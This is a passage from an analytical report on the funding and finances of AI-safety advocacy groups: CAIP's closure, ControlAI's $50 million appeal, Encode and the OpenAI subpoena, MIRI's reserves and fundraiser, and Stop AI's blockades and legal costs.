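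The strategy is reasonable, and it explains why a donor might support a lobbying group that had not changed any law. But it only works if the group still exists when the crisis comes. CAIP was mainly building relationships between its staff and congressional staff, which lose much of their value once the lobbyists take other jobs. A group with this strategy has more reason than most to keep money in reserve, even if that means hiring fewer people.

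### From half-hour calls to ten salaries

Four volunteers with no political experience launched CAIP in June 2023. Lightspeed Grants and private donors provided its first funding, and the group said in its launch announcement that it was short of funds. Much of the original team left soon after CAIP made its first professional hires that winter. Thomas Larsen, its first chief executive, left in spring 2024. Green-Lowe, originally the legislative director, ended up running the organisation while still writing its legislation, recruiting its staff and, until October 2024, drafting all its grant applications.

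CAIP spent little at first. Impala, a site that compiles data on non-profits, lists CAIP's revenue as $673,200 and its operating budget as $301,500 for the 2024 filing year. CAIP's financial year begins on 1 June, so these figures probably cover its first twelve months. They come from a machine-written summary and are only a rough guide. If they are right, CAIP had around $370,000 left over, which would have lasted another 15 months at the same level of spending, but less than three months with the team it had in January 2025.

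Fundraising seemed easy in 2024. Several donors gave at least $100,000 each after a single half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that he needed about 80 hours to recruit an employee and one hour to raise the money for that person's salary for a year. He concluded that good candidates were scarcer than money and hired them as fast as he could find them.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also supported CAIP. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $288,000 for CAIP's general support, including $10,000 it had already received as a speculation grant. In the same round, MIRI got $54,000 and Encode $50,000, though both would get far more from SFF a year later. CAIP's $288,000 would cover only about two months of its costs at full strength, and SFF awarded more than five times as much to another 501(c)(4), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

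The panel also had little interest in giving CAIP more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) shows how the recommenders would have spent a larger budget. With another $5 million, they would have added nothing for CAIP, or too little to list, and with another $10 million they would have added $90,000. SFF listed amounts below $100,000 only if they were at least a tenth of what the group had requested, so CAIP's request can't have been much above $900,000. CAIP therefore received at least 30% of what it asked for, which is a respectable share.

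### Fixed costs and a small reserve

By May 2025, when Green-Lowe appealed to the public, CAIP's position was this:

- Costs: $1.6 million ÷ 12 = about $133,000 a month
- Reserve: $150,000
- Runway: $150,000 ÷ $133,000 = 1.1 months

Even that was slightly optimistic, because CAIP had to keep some money to pay staff for unused leave and close the corporation in an orderly way. Green-Lowe expected to lay everyone off at the end of the month.

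CAIP spent about 93% of its budget on salaries and health insurance. Cancelling every event, giving up its office and cutting all other administrative costs would have saved about $112,000 a year, less than one month's spending. Like PauseAI US, it could not have saved much more without dismissing staff.

CAIP's income came in large, irregular amounts. A group waiting on an SFF round needs six to eight months of expenses in reserve in case it is turned down. For CAIP, that would have meant between $800,000 and $1.07 million, five to seven times what it held.

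Green-Lowe denied that the crisis came from bad planning. He wrote that he had chosen what looked like a modest team for the money available in 2024, and that funding then suddenly fell by more than half. But the team was far too big for his reserve, even if it was modest for the income he expected. Each position cost about $160,000 a year. If CAIP had left one of its ten positions empty for a year, the savings would have paid for the other nine for nearly six more weeks.

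### Who said no in 2025

Green-Lowe listed eight funders who had turned CAIP down: Open Philanthropy; Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors; the Long-Term Future Fund; Macroscopic Ventures; Manifund; MIRI; and two individual funders, the writer Scott Alexander and JueYan Zhang. In May he wrote that none of them had offered specific criticism of CAIP's work.

The emails he published a few weeks later are vague, but Open Philanthropy's contains criticism. The staff member who wrote it praised CAIP's thinking on policy and said its lobbying record was better than Open Philanthropy had first thought, though still not good enough. The staff member also had "doubts about CAIP's political aptitudes", and explained that Open Philanthropy held 501(c)(4)s to an especially high standard because so few donors would fund them. There were also now several good advocacy groups, the staff member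 wrote, and too few donors to support them all. Longview said CAIP was doing good work but that its own donors already had more promising options than they could fund. Macroscopic Ventures gave no reason.

The Long-Term Future Fund rejected CAIP with a form letter in March 2024, when money seemed easy to get. Green-Lowe tried again a year later, but his email landed in a spam folder, so the fund did not really refuse CAIP in 2025.

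CAIP still had five possible sources of money.

| Source | Difficulty | When the money might come |
|---|---|---|
| FLI | Very strong competition | Decision in June |
| SFF | New limits on grants to 501(c)(4)s | September or October |
| Siegel Foundation | Had not agreed to consider an application | Towards the end of 2025 |
| A private donor | Had pledged to a planned 501(c)(3) partner, which the IRS had not yet approved | Unknown |
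| Manifund appeal | Covered one project, on chemical and biological risks | Unknown |

With its reserve gone by the end of May, CAIP would have needed another $533,000 to reach the end of September and $933,000 to reach the end of the year. Some of the money in the table would have come with restrictions, since the private donor's pledge was to a charity and the Manifund appeal was for a single project. Green-Lowe thought that even if all five sources gave generously, the money would barely cover 2025 and leave nothing for the start of 2026.

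### Could half the team have done the job?

Green-Lowe considered cutting staff and decided it made no sense. CAIP had two lobbyists for all 785 offices, so dropping one would mean neglecting some important ones. The lobbyists needed policy experts to answer technical questions, organisers to bring in voters and other interest groups, someone to deal with the press, and managers to coordinate them. When CAIP had tried doing without some of these people, congressional offices asked whom it represented and what other groups thought of its bill, and it lost credibility because it had no good answer. Lowering pay would not have worked either, because salaries were already below the market rate, and when CAIP offered even less in 2024, the candidates tended to have serious and obvious problems.

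Imagine a team of five: a director, a lobbyist, a policy expert, an organiser who also handles the press, and someone to run operations. It would cost about $67,000 a month. How long it could have lasted depends on when CAIP made the cut:

- **Cut at the start of May:** $150,000 ÷ $67,000 = about 2¼ months, until early July
- **Five people instead of ten since January:** ($150,000 + 4 × $67,000) ÷ $67,000 = about 6¼ months, until early November

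The calculation assumes the same income and ignores what CAIP would have owed to people who left. Cutting staff in May would have kept it open long enough to hear from FLI, but not until SFF paid its grants in the autumn. With a smaller team from January, it could have waited for both. Cuts might have saved the organisation four months earlier, but they would not have helped much by the time Green-Lowe argued against them.

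CAIP's own history suggests that a staff of five could have been useful. It had five or fewer full-time employees for most of its first year, and it published the first version of its model bill before that year ended. PauseAI US was lobbying Congress with a staff of three. One lobbyist could not have visited every office, but two lobbyists never came close to that either, and one could have concentrated on the few committees that handle most AI bills. Green-Lowe is more convincing about credibility, because a lobbyist with no supporters behind them is easy to ignore. That is a good reason to keep an organiser on a small team, but it doesn't show that the team needs ten people.

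### An appeal with 30 days left

CAIP's website accepted gifts of up to $10,000, and Green-Lowe asked anyone considering a larger gift to contact him. Fourteen people giving the maximum would have covered one month of CAIP's costs, and 160 would have covered a year. If the typical gift had been $220, as in Holly Elmore's first appeal, CAIP would have needed about 600 donors every month, compared with the roughly 1,400 people who subscribed to its newsletter.

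One reader gave $10,000, enough to run CAIP for a little more than two days. The reader had worried that CAIP might close anyway and the money would be wasted, and every other donor had the same reason to hold back. Manifund's refundable pledges solve this problem, but CAIP used them only for its project on chemical and biological risks. Gifts through its own website had no such protection. The same reader had more money in a donor-advised fund but could not give it to CAIP because of CAIP's tax status.

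Readers also had to decide within days about an organisation that professional funders had considered for months and rejected. One reader pointed out that those funders could see the same strong case and still weren't paying, and thought outsiders should give that some weight. Another found it odd that a group few people on the forum had heard from was using a new account to ask for $1.6 million. Green-Lowe replied that CAIP had sent donors detailed reports and invited the public to its events, but accepted that it might have been wise to post earlier. CAIP had never seen the public as a promising source of large sums, and turned to it only after professional funders had turned CAIP down.

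The team was also already breaking up. The communications director had left to write a book, and others were looking for work with Green-Lowe's encouragement. That was decent with only a month's money left, but it meant that donors who wanted to save an experienced team could not be sure how much of it would remain. An appeal six months earlier would still have had trouble competing with research groups for attention, but donors could have asked questions, seen others give and expected the staff to stay.

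### Why did the money stop?

The two accounts differ most about how far CAIP itself was to blame. Green-Lowe thinks funders misjudged a good organisation because they relied on gossip and instinct instead of written criteria. Williams began with a similar view, then talked to people who knew the funders and came to think that CAIP's own mistakes had mattered more. Several of them said the most important mistake was hiring too fast. Some employees did not suit their jobs, the team lacked technical expertise, and a later reorganisation solved only part of the problem. Disagreements within CAIP about how to pursue its mission also contributed to two founding members leaving early.

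Green-Lowe does not list hiring among the causes, but noted in a later discussion of recruitment that an organisation with six months of money and one or two jobs to fill has little reason to spend dozens of hours improving how it hires. This may have been part of CAIP's trouble. Having only a few months of money encourages hurried hiring, and if the results disappoint funders, the organisation has even less time before its money runs out.

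He puts more weight on Larsen's departure. One commenter suggested that funders had trusted Larsen personally and lost interest when he left, and Green-Lowe agreed that they had relied far too heavily on that trust. In one comment, Green-Lowe called Larsen's reasons for leaving mostly private. In another, he said that Larsen had found political change harder than expected, did not think CAIP was powerful enough to succeed in the time left before superintelligence, and wanted to do research and forecasting instead. A funder could reasonably care about the second set, since few people knew CAIP better than its first chief executive. However, the timing does not fit this theory well, because Larsen left in the spring of 2024 and SFF recommended its $288,000 in the second half of that year.

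Bad opinions of CAIP could also spread easily, so the eight refusals may have rested on the opinions of far fewer than eight people. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, who had worked at CAIP until February 2024, told Green-Lowe that political advocacy in general looked unpromising and that CAIP was not getting results. An SFF recommender admitted to knowing little about Washington and "mainly deferring to what DC people told me".

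At least one major donor tried to judge a group's effectiveness by estimating how much good its favoured laws would do and how close they had come to passing. Green-Lowe did not see why this counted against CAIP, whose bill was unlikely to pass but would have done a great deal of good if it had. By this method, a bill with a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing is worth as much as one with a one-in-ten chance if it would do a hundred times as much good. Nobody can measure either number well for a law that doesn't exist yet, so two careful people could easily disagree about CAIP. Open Philanthropy's doubts about CAIP's political skill are more concrete, but the email gave no examples.

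Williams also thinks that funders demand too much of advocacy groups. Funders fear that a clumsy group will exhaust politicians' patience or make AI safety a partisan cause. CAIP worked with both parties to avoid making the issue partisan, and Williams never heard anyone argue that it had done more harm than good. Funders' high standards help explain why CAIP had so few institutions to turn to, but they don't by themselves explain why its funding fell in 2025, unless those standards had risen.

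CAIP probably lost funding because it faced better competition, as Open Philanthropy's email and SFF's grants both suggest. The AI Policy Institute, which also lobbies, received $142,000 in SFF's 2024 round and $1,635,000 in 2025. Some funders were evidently still willing to pay for political work, so CAIP could have lost funding even if its own work had not gotten worse.

Hostile press coverage is the weakest explanation. A commenter who works in government relations thought that articles in *Politico* and elsewhere linking advocacy groups to their rich backers had made prominent donors nervous, but did not know whether this had affected CAIP. Press coverage does not come up in any of the refusals that Green-Lowe published, and both he and Williams say that coverage of groups like theirs had become much friendlier by 2025.

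Most likely, CAIP hired ten people on the strength of a good reputation, some of the hiring went badly, and funders then found other groups they liked better. Green-Lowe is right that funders made these decisions informally and told him too little. He wrote that if he had known in 2023 what donors expected, he might have refused the job or run CAIP differently. But the same informality had helped him in 2024, when people gave six-figure sums after talking for half an hour. Donors could stop giving just as easily, and CAIP had committed almost all of the money to salaries.

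### No successor yet

Green-Lowe announced the closure in June 2025. He maintained the corporation and the website and offered to return full-time if someone found the funding. He has since said he would consider a job in recruitment.

Williams compiled CAIP's internal documents for anyone who wanted to start again, and met several people who liked the idea of a "CAIP 2.0". No group seems to have publicly taken over the documents or the bill. Other groups do parts of CAIP's work. The AI Policy Network lobbies Congress about superintelligence and national security, and the Secure AI Project promotes safety laws in the states. But when writing the post-mortem, Williams knew of no advocacy group still drafting a comprehensive federal bill to reduce catastrophic risk. Williams planned to give some money to the Secure AI Project and save some in case a new group needed help starting.

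## ControlAI, Encode and MIRI: advocates with larger budgets

In April 2026, ten months after CAIP closed, the lobbying group ControlAI asked rich donors for about $50 million a year, roughly thirty times what CAIP had cost to run. ControlAI wants an international ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. MIRI, which wants much the same thing, had received $10 million from one person a few months before ControlAI's request, so not every group that calls for a halt has been short of money.

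### ControlAI and its countable results

ControlAI started in October 2023 and ran three campaigns in its first months, including one against deepfakes. Since the end of 2024 it has worked only on the danger that artificial superintelligence (ASI) could cause human extinction. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, with Amadori and Alfour, compares the group's method to the way companies manage sales. Staff brief legislators and then ask them to sign a public statement. They also count how often the legislators they have briefed speak publicly about extinction or about preventing superintelligence.

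By the time of the appeal, 120 legislators had signed, nearly all of them British, and the group had counted 21 public declarations in the UK. About half of those it briefed agreed to sign. In Canada, a single employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 legislators in about six months, and the Canadian parliament held several hearings on AI risks.

A donor can use these numbers to see what the money bought without having to judge anyone's political skill, which Open Philanthropy doubted at CAIP. But the British statement is much milder than ControlAI's goal. It warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, then asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. A politician could sign it and still oppose an international ban. The signatures are therefore good evidence that ControlAI can get politicians to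 endorse a warning about extinction, but weaker evidence of support for a ban.

Its American work also looks similar to CAIP's. With about one employee in the US, ControlAI met 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices in five months. That is about 18 offices a month. CAIP averaged the same number of meetings, though its total included repeat visits. ControlAI needed fewer lobbyists, but it could draw on colleagues elsewhere for research and publicity.

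### Who pays for ControlAI?

ControlAI's appeal names no donors and gives no figure for its income or reserves. In the United States it is a 501(c)(4), whose tax returns show income but not donors' names. In Britain it is a non-profit but not a registered charity, so the charity regulator does not publish its accounts. ControlAI is not on SFF's 2025 list, and it is unclear whether Coefficient Giving has ever funded it.

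*Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), a donor's review of AI policy groups, calls ControlAI the most transparent of the 501(c)(4)s it considered. This is fair to say of ControlAI's campaign, since the group explains its methods and publishes its results in detail, but not of its funding. PauseAI Global, by contrast, lists its donors and what each one gave.

ControlAI asks individuals for at least $100,000 and has no system for accepting smaller gifts, so a few people or institutions probably supply most of its income. It could try to raise money from its 180,000 email subscribers, about 2% of whom act when it asks them to contact a legislator. If the same share gave $100 each, ControlAI would raise $360,000, about five times what PauseAI Global received from all its small donors in two and a half years. Fewer subscribers would probably give money than contact a legislator, but even a quarter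 as many gifts would pay for part of a lobbying team.

Fournes of PauseAI gave no figures when he called ControlAI's operating budget "an order of magnitude above ours", but ControlAI's size allows a rough check. It had fewer than 15 staff in 2025. Suppose that each position cost as much as one at CAIP, and that half of the roughly 200 million views its messages received came from advertising at a typical YouTube price of $9 per thousand:

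- Staff: 14 × $160,000 = about $2.2 million
- Advertising: 100 million views × $9 ÷ 1,000 = $0.9 million
- Total: about $3.1 million

PauseAI Global's budget had been about $200,000 a year until the middle of 2026, so this estimate would make ControlAI's about fifteen times larger. But PauseAI Global may have been spending $57,000 a month by then, or nearly $700,000 a year, and ControlAI's 2025 budget would be only four or five times that. Fournes's remark is plausible for most of PauseAI's history but probably exaggerates the gap in 2026, unless ControlAI's budget had also grown a lot by then.

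### The case for $50 million

With $50 million a year, ControlAI would hire about 18 people to brief Congress and six to work on state legislatures. It would also match its British campaign in every other G7 country and in EU institutions. The budget assumes about $16 million for advertising. Miotti and his colleagues call the total very rough and say ControlAI could actually need from $30 million to $80 million.

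*$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, the version of the appeal posted on the forum LessWrong, puts the chance of winning an international ban at about 10% with $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. One reader objected that nothing in the post explained why the higher figure was 30% instead of 3% or 0.3%. Another replied that people there often use gut estimates to show how confident they are. A footnote in the appeal does say that the probabilities come mostly from gut feeling.

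The same footnote lists six barriers the campaign must overcome. They include growing very fast without ruining the group's internal culture, making superintelligence one of the ten most prominent issues in the United States and two or three other major countries, and persuading the United States and China to enforce a ban or, if China refuses, having a coalition strong enough to deter it. If the chances of overcoming each barrier were equal and independent, each would have to be about 68% to give a 10% chance overall (0.68⁶ ≈ 0.1). At 50% each, the overall chance would be 1.6%.

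The barriers are not fully independent, since a government is more likely to support a ban once voters care about it. Even so, 68% seems far too high for the last barrier. A donor could still find a 1% chance of success worth $50 million a year if success would prevent human extinction, but should not treat the 10% as a forecast based on evidence.

By ControlAI's own figures, the first $50 million is also much better value than the rest. It buys ten percentage points at $5 million per point, while the next $450 million buys twenty at $22.5 million per point.

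Few funders could pay even the smaller sum. It equals 79% of SFF's main round in 2026 and about 5% of what Coefficient Giving expected to put into AI that year. ControlAI would also have needed a charity as host to apply to SFF's round. So the appeal makes sense mainly if it is aimed at a few very rich people, some of whom may already fund ControlAI.

### Encode's move from volunteers to staff

Encode has asked for less and has already helped pass a law. Sneha Revanur leads the group, which used to be called Encode Justice and relied on young volunteers. In 2024 it co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. In California, outside groups that help write and promote a bill count as its sponsors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but in 2025 he signed SB 53, a weaker bill that Encode also co-sponsored. The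 new law makes large developers publish their safety plans and protects employees who report dangers.

Mowshowitz thought Encode had done a great deal with very little money and deserved the chance to hire professionals. His main worry was that youth groups tend to drift towards left-wing causes, which could distract Encode from catastrophic risk. He also liked that its members came from outside the usual AI safety organisations. That background may help Encode with legislators, who can dismiss safety groups as a small circle of people with the same donors.

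SFF recommended $50,000 for Encode in 2024 and $516,000 in 2025, including $234,000 that had already gone out as a speculation grant. At CAIP's cost per position, the 2025 money would employ about three people for a year. SFF's 2026 rules may have made the grant hard to repeat, because the donor's review lists gifts to Encode as not tax-deductible, and Encode would have needed a charity as host.

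The size of FLI's support is unclear because the forum comment that called its grant fairly large and SFF's smaller gave no amounts. If the comment referred to SFF's 2024 grant, FLI gave more than $50,000. If it referred to the 2025 grant, FLI gave more than half a million. Either funder could therefore be Encode's largest source. Encode's total income and reserves are also unclear, as is whether Coefficient Giving has ever funded it.

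### The subpoena from OpenAI

In the summer of 2025, while California was still debating SB 53, OpenAI sent Encode a subpoena asking about its funders and any contact with Elon Musk. Encode had filed in support of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. A sheriff's deputy also came to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, with a demand for his private messages about SB 53 to legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

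Calvin described this on social media in October, after SB 53 had become law. He said that he had not given OpenAI the documents it wanted, and that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. He believed OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had been quick to side with Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding, so it was legitimate to ask who was behind it.

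Kwon's reply offered no evidence of a payment from Musk. The closest connection is through FLI, which received $10 million from Musk in 2015 and later supported Encode. But most of FLI's later money came from Vitalik Buterin, and a gift made ten years earlier would hardly have given Musk a say in FLI's grants. OpenAI had some reason to ask about the finances of an organisation that had joined a lawsuit against it. Its demand for messages about a state bill is much harder to justify, because those messages would contain little about Musk's money.

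The dispute shows a practical drawback of keeping donors private. If Encode had published a full list of its donors, OpenAI would have found it harder to hint at a secret backer. PauseAI UK, which keeps its large donors anonymous, would be more exposed to the same accusation. Encode had a staff lawyer who could answer the demand and explain it to the public, whereas a group run by two or three organisers would have had to pay a lawyer or find one who would help for free.

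### The Secure AI Project

The Secure AI Project worked with Encode on SB 53 and promotes similar bills in other states. It wants AI companies to publish safety and security plans and to follow them. Nick Beckstead, a former grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, leads it. The group has asked individuals for gifts of any size to show that it has broad support, the opposite of ControlAI's approach. This is sensible for a sponsor of bills, because opponents like to portray AI laws as the project of a few billionaires, and a long list of ordinary donors helps rebut that. But small gifts would matter to its budget only in large numbers, since it would take 5,200 gifts of $100 to match the $520,000 it received from SFF as an advance in the 2025 round. Mowshowitz, who has worked with the group, rated its need for funding as high. It is unclear whether Coefficient Giving has supported the group, and Beckstead's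 old job does not establish that it has.

### How MIRI could afford to change its mind

MIRI spent about two decades on technical research into how to build superintelligent AI without a catastrophe. Around 2022 it began to move away from this work because it had concluded that the work was very unlikely to succeed in time. It now tries to persuade the public and governments to stop the race to build such AI. Few research institutes could make this change without risking their funding, because people who pay for mathematics may not want to pay for a political campaign.

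MIRI's *Top Contributors* gives lifetime totals, up to April 2026, for donors who agreed to be named. These are the largest, together with FLI:

| Donor | Total given |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $15.9 million |
| Vitalik Buterin | $5.4 million |
| SFF | $3.4 million |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1.6 million |
| Thiel Foundation | $1.6 million |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $1.1 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $0.8 million |
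| FLI | $0.4 million |

Open Philanthropy is by far the largest funder. It began funding MIRI in 2016 and made its biggest grant, $7.7 million over two years, in 2020. MIRI was then still a research organisation, so this money doesn't show that Open Philanthropy supported a halt. Gifts from SFF and from Tallinn directly total $5 million, probably nearly all of it Tallinn's money.

The list leaves out what was then MIRI's largest gift, because the donor is anonymous. MIRI announced the gift, cryptocurrency worth $15.6 million, in May 2021, during a boom in cryptocurrency prices. Buterin gave about $4.4 million in the same period. The anonymous donor limited MIRI to spending $2.5 million of the gift a year until 2024, with the rest available in 2025. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year in total from 2019 to 2024, so the gift could cover between a third and almost half of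 its annual spending. Because of the limit, a large part of the money was still unspent when MIRI changed course.

As a result, MIRI held no public fundraiser between 2019 and the end of 2025. *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) put MIRI's reserves at about two years of spending. MIRI could hire communications and policy staff, and give its leaders time to write a book, before it had to find out whether donors would support the new plan. The book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came out in September 2025 and reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. According to MIRI (2025), producing and promoting it cost far more than it earned.

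MIRI started its campaign with two years of reserves, so it could lose some donors and still have time to find others. With only one month of money, as CAIP had in its last spring, MIRI would have had to ask for donations after giving up its old work and before the new work had produced results. Some donors would have left, and MIRI would have had to replace them at once or soften its message.

The drawback of this protection is that an organisation that does not need its donors can ignore them even when they have good reasons to be sceptical, as they sometimes do. MIRI's reserves let its leaders act on an unpopular belief, which is valuable only if the belief is right. Some of the people whose gifts paid for MIRI's campaign had also given to a research institute and might have preferred to keep funding research. MIRI wrote in 2025 that it did not know how many of its past funders would support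 the new work.

### The fundraiser of December 2025

MIRI expected to end 2025 having spent about $7.1 million that year and with $10 million left. Its middle estimate for 2026 was a budget of $8 million, split between three areas:

- Outreach, including the communications team: $3.2 million
- Operations: $2.6 million
- Research: $2.3 million

"Research" here mostly covers different work than it did ten years ago. Much of it is the work of the governance team, which studies how countries could monitor AI chips and wrote the draft international agreement. MIRI still supports a small amount of technical alignment research.

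MIRI had $10 million in the bank, enough to run for 15 months without another gift. That was a long reserve by the standards of the PauseAI groups, but MIRI aims to hold two years of spending, or $16 million. It therefore set a fundraising target of $6 million, of which SFF would supply $1.6 million by matching other people's gifts.

MIRI raised $1,802,437 from about 350 donors and claimed the whole match, for a total of $3.4 million, or 57% of the target. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) calls this its most successful fundraiser ever. The full match was in some doubt until the end, because MIRI had received only $514,853 by Christmas. About a third of the final amount came in on 31 December. The first count in January was just over $1.6 million, barely enough for the full match, and rose later as cheques and employers' contributions arrived.

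MIRI's two published totals differ by $7,000, apparently because one uses a rounded figure for the $1,607,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). This suggests that SFF made the entire grant depend on matching gifts, including the $215,000 it lists as a speculation grant. SFF attached matching conditions to some speculation grants in that round. If MIRI's was one of them, MIRI had less guaranteed money going into December than SFF's list seems to show.

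MIRI describes the people who gave the $1.8 million as small donors, but the average gift was about $5,150, and around 50 people gave roughly $5,000 or more. Returning donors made up fewer than half of the total but gave 62% of the money. They averaged about $7,200 each, compared with about $3,500 for the 195 new donors. The returning donors are the best evidence that MIRI did not lose all its old supporters when it changed course, though the figures don't show how many others stopped giving. MIRI thought that a fall in cryptocurrency prices had reduced donations, since people who hold cryptocurrency have given generously in good years.

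One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) wanted a list of what MIRI had produced and spent in recent years. MIRI had kept much of its research private because it feared publishing would help people build dangerous AI. The commenter thought this might be reasonable when asking a few rich donors for money, but was a poor way to approach the public. The criticism is fair for MIRI's research years but matters less for its campaign, because anyone can read its book and draft agreement.

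Two much larger gifts followed. In January 2026 a donor approached MIRI and gave $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser, and soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. MIRI says these gifts and the fundraiser roughly tripled its reserves. Adding up the published amounts gives a slightly lower figure:

- Reserves expected at the end of 2025: $10 million
- Fundraiser and SFF match: $3.4 million
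- Anonymous donor: $2.9 million
- Moskovitz: $10 million
- Total: $26.3 million
- Runway at $8 million a year: 39 months

MIRI thanks Moskovitz by name and does not mention Coefficient Giving. His gift made up 61% of the $16.3 million MIRI raised that winter, close to FLI's 59% share of PauseAI Global's income. But MIRI put most of the gift into reserves, so it would have about three years to adjust if he never gave again.

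### What these groups had that poorer ones lacked

MIRI's biggest advantage was its age. It had been gathering supporters since 2000, and some of them became rich from cryptocurrency while they still cared about its work. In December 2025 it could write to past donors, while PauseAI UK was about to make its first public appeal for money. PauseAI could not have received a gift like MIRI's in 2021 because it did not exist yet.

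Having money also made it easier to raise more. Moskovitz and the anonymous donor gave MIRI $12.9 million when it already had enough money to run for well over a year. Unlike CAIP's last donors, they did not have to worry that MIRI would close anyway, and they could expect their gifts to pay for new work.

Personal connections probably helped too. In SFF's 2025 round, the three recommenders on the Freedom Track supplied 96% of the money for MIRI, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Mowshowitz was one of the three, so his praise for these groups is not independent evidence that SFF chose well. Beckstead knew from his years at Open Philanthropy how large funders make decisions. Several of ControlAI's leaders, including Miotti, came from Conjecture, an AI start-up where they may have met wealthy investors. These connections do not mean that anyone acted improperly, but a volunteer who has just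 started a local protest group does not have them.

The strictness of a group's demands explains little about its budget. MIRI and ControlAI want a halt at least as firm as PauseAI's, while CAIP asked for much less and closed. The groups differ more in their methods. MIRI, ControlAI and Encode mostly write, advertise and talk to politicians, which may suit donors who worry about being linked to street protests. FLI, though, has funded both kinds of work.

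Better results could also explain part of the difference, since ControlAI's signatures and Encode's part in SB 53 are real achievements. But money helps to produce results, so the richer groups' longer lists of successes do not prove that they use it better. PauseAI UK, which has a budget of about £100,000 a year, got about half as many signatures for its letter to Google DeepMind as ControlAI has on its statement. If ControlAI spends even a third of its estimated $3.1 million in Britain, it has paid more for each signature. The comparison is rough, because the letter was about a single company's broken promise and may have been easier to sign, but it gives no reason to think that PauseAI UK was wasting its donors' money.

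## Stop AI and other volunteer campaigns

PauseAI UK spent little to gather its signatures, but it still has staff to pay. Stop AI, a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area, has operated since 2024 without any known grant. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and at least two of them have been jailed or face jail time. These methods cost very little, but they make the group hard for institutions to fund.

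### From protest to blockade

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI after taking part in PauseAI. They wanted to break the law peacefully, which PauseAI forbids, and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman that she had "kicked them out". They also wanted more than a pause. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* reports that in 2025 Stop AI demanded that the US government shut down OpenAI, close every other company building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) and ban such AI permanently.

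In September and October 2024 the two founders blocked the road outside one OpenAI office and, on two other days, the entrance to another. Stop AI announced that they would go on trial in January 2025 and plead necessity, the defence that breaking a law was justified because it prevented a greater harm, in this case an AI that could kill everyone. An acquittal would not have bound other courts, so a later blockade could still have led to a trial.

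Stop AI needed hardly any money for its protests. It met on Wednesdays in a San Francisco sports bar and on Sundays in a pub. A blockade requires only a few people who are willing to be arrested, and Reichstadter held his hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters alone.

### Who gave Stop AI its money?

Stop AI does not seem to have published its legal form, its income or the names of its donors. It had a fund, so someone was donating, though perhaps only its own members. *Remmelt's Quick takes* (2024), a list of places to donate for people who want to restrict AI companies, included Stop AI and described its work as "barricading OpenAI". The list appeared on 21 October 2024, the day of the founders' third blockade. The amount it raised for Stop AI is unknown. Stop AI is not among the recipients of SFF's 2025 grants, and no institution is known to have supported it.

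American tax law would have complicated a grant even if a foundation had been interested. In 1975 the IRS decided, in Revenue Ruling 75-384, that a peace group could be neither a 501(c)(3) nor a 501(c)(4) because its main activity was holding protests at which it urged people to break local laws. An organisation that mainly blocks doors would probably have the same problem, but one that mostly holds legal marches would have a better case, even if a few members acted on their own initiative and were arrested.

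Without charity status, Stop AI would have faced at least the same obstacles as CAIP with donor-advised funds and private foundations.

### Who pays for an arrest

Stop AI's largest potential cost was legal defence, and the public paid for at least some of it. Wilkins reported in *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* that in November 2025 the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, served OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena to testify. Altman was on stage at a San Francisco theatre at the time, and the incident made national news, which gave Stop AI some of its best publicity for free.

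A private defence could have been expensive. Suppose a lawyer charged $400 an hour and spent 100 hours on a jury trial:

- Cost of one defence: 100 × $400 = $40,000

That is more than five times what Elmore raised in her first public appeal. Public defenders handle only criminal charges, so if OpenAI had sued Stop AI for the cost of a blockade, the group would have needed to hire a lawyer or find one who would work for free.

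Members bear the remaining costs. By June 2026 a jury had convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, a 68-year-old organiser, for her part in a blockade of OpenAI's headquarters in February 2025. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* lists four offences, including unlawful assembly. Kaufmyn received two weeks in jail, plus fines and fees that she could settle with 128 hours of community service, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Those hours would earn roughly $2,400 at San Francisco's minimum wage of about $19 an hour.

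Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that Kaufmyn had been prepared to go to jail if it helped to spread the group's warnings. Few people can do the same, because someone with young children, a visa or a job that requires a clean record risks far more than $2,400. Kaufmyn's case also took about 16 months from the blockade to the verdict. A group can start a blockade with almost no money, but it may run short of people who can risk another arrest.

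### The fight over the funds

Stop AI nearly broke up in November 2025. On the 16th, Kirchner argued with other members about the wording of messages for a demonstration, and the planning meeting broke down. That evening he allegedly went to Matthew Hall, the newly elected leader, and demanded access to the group's money.

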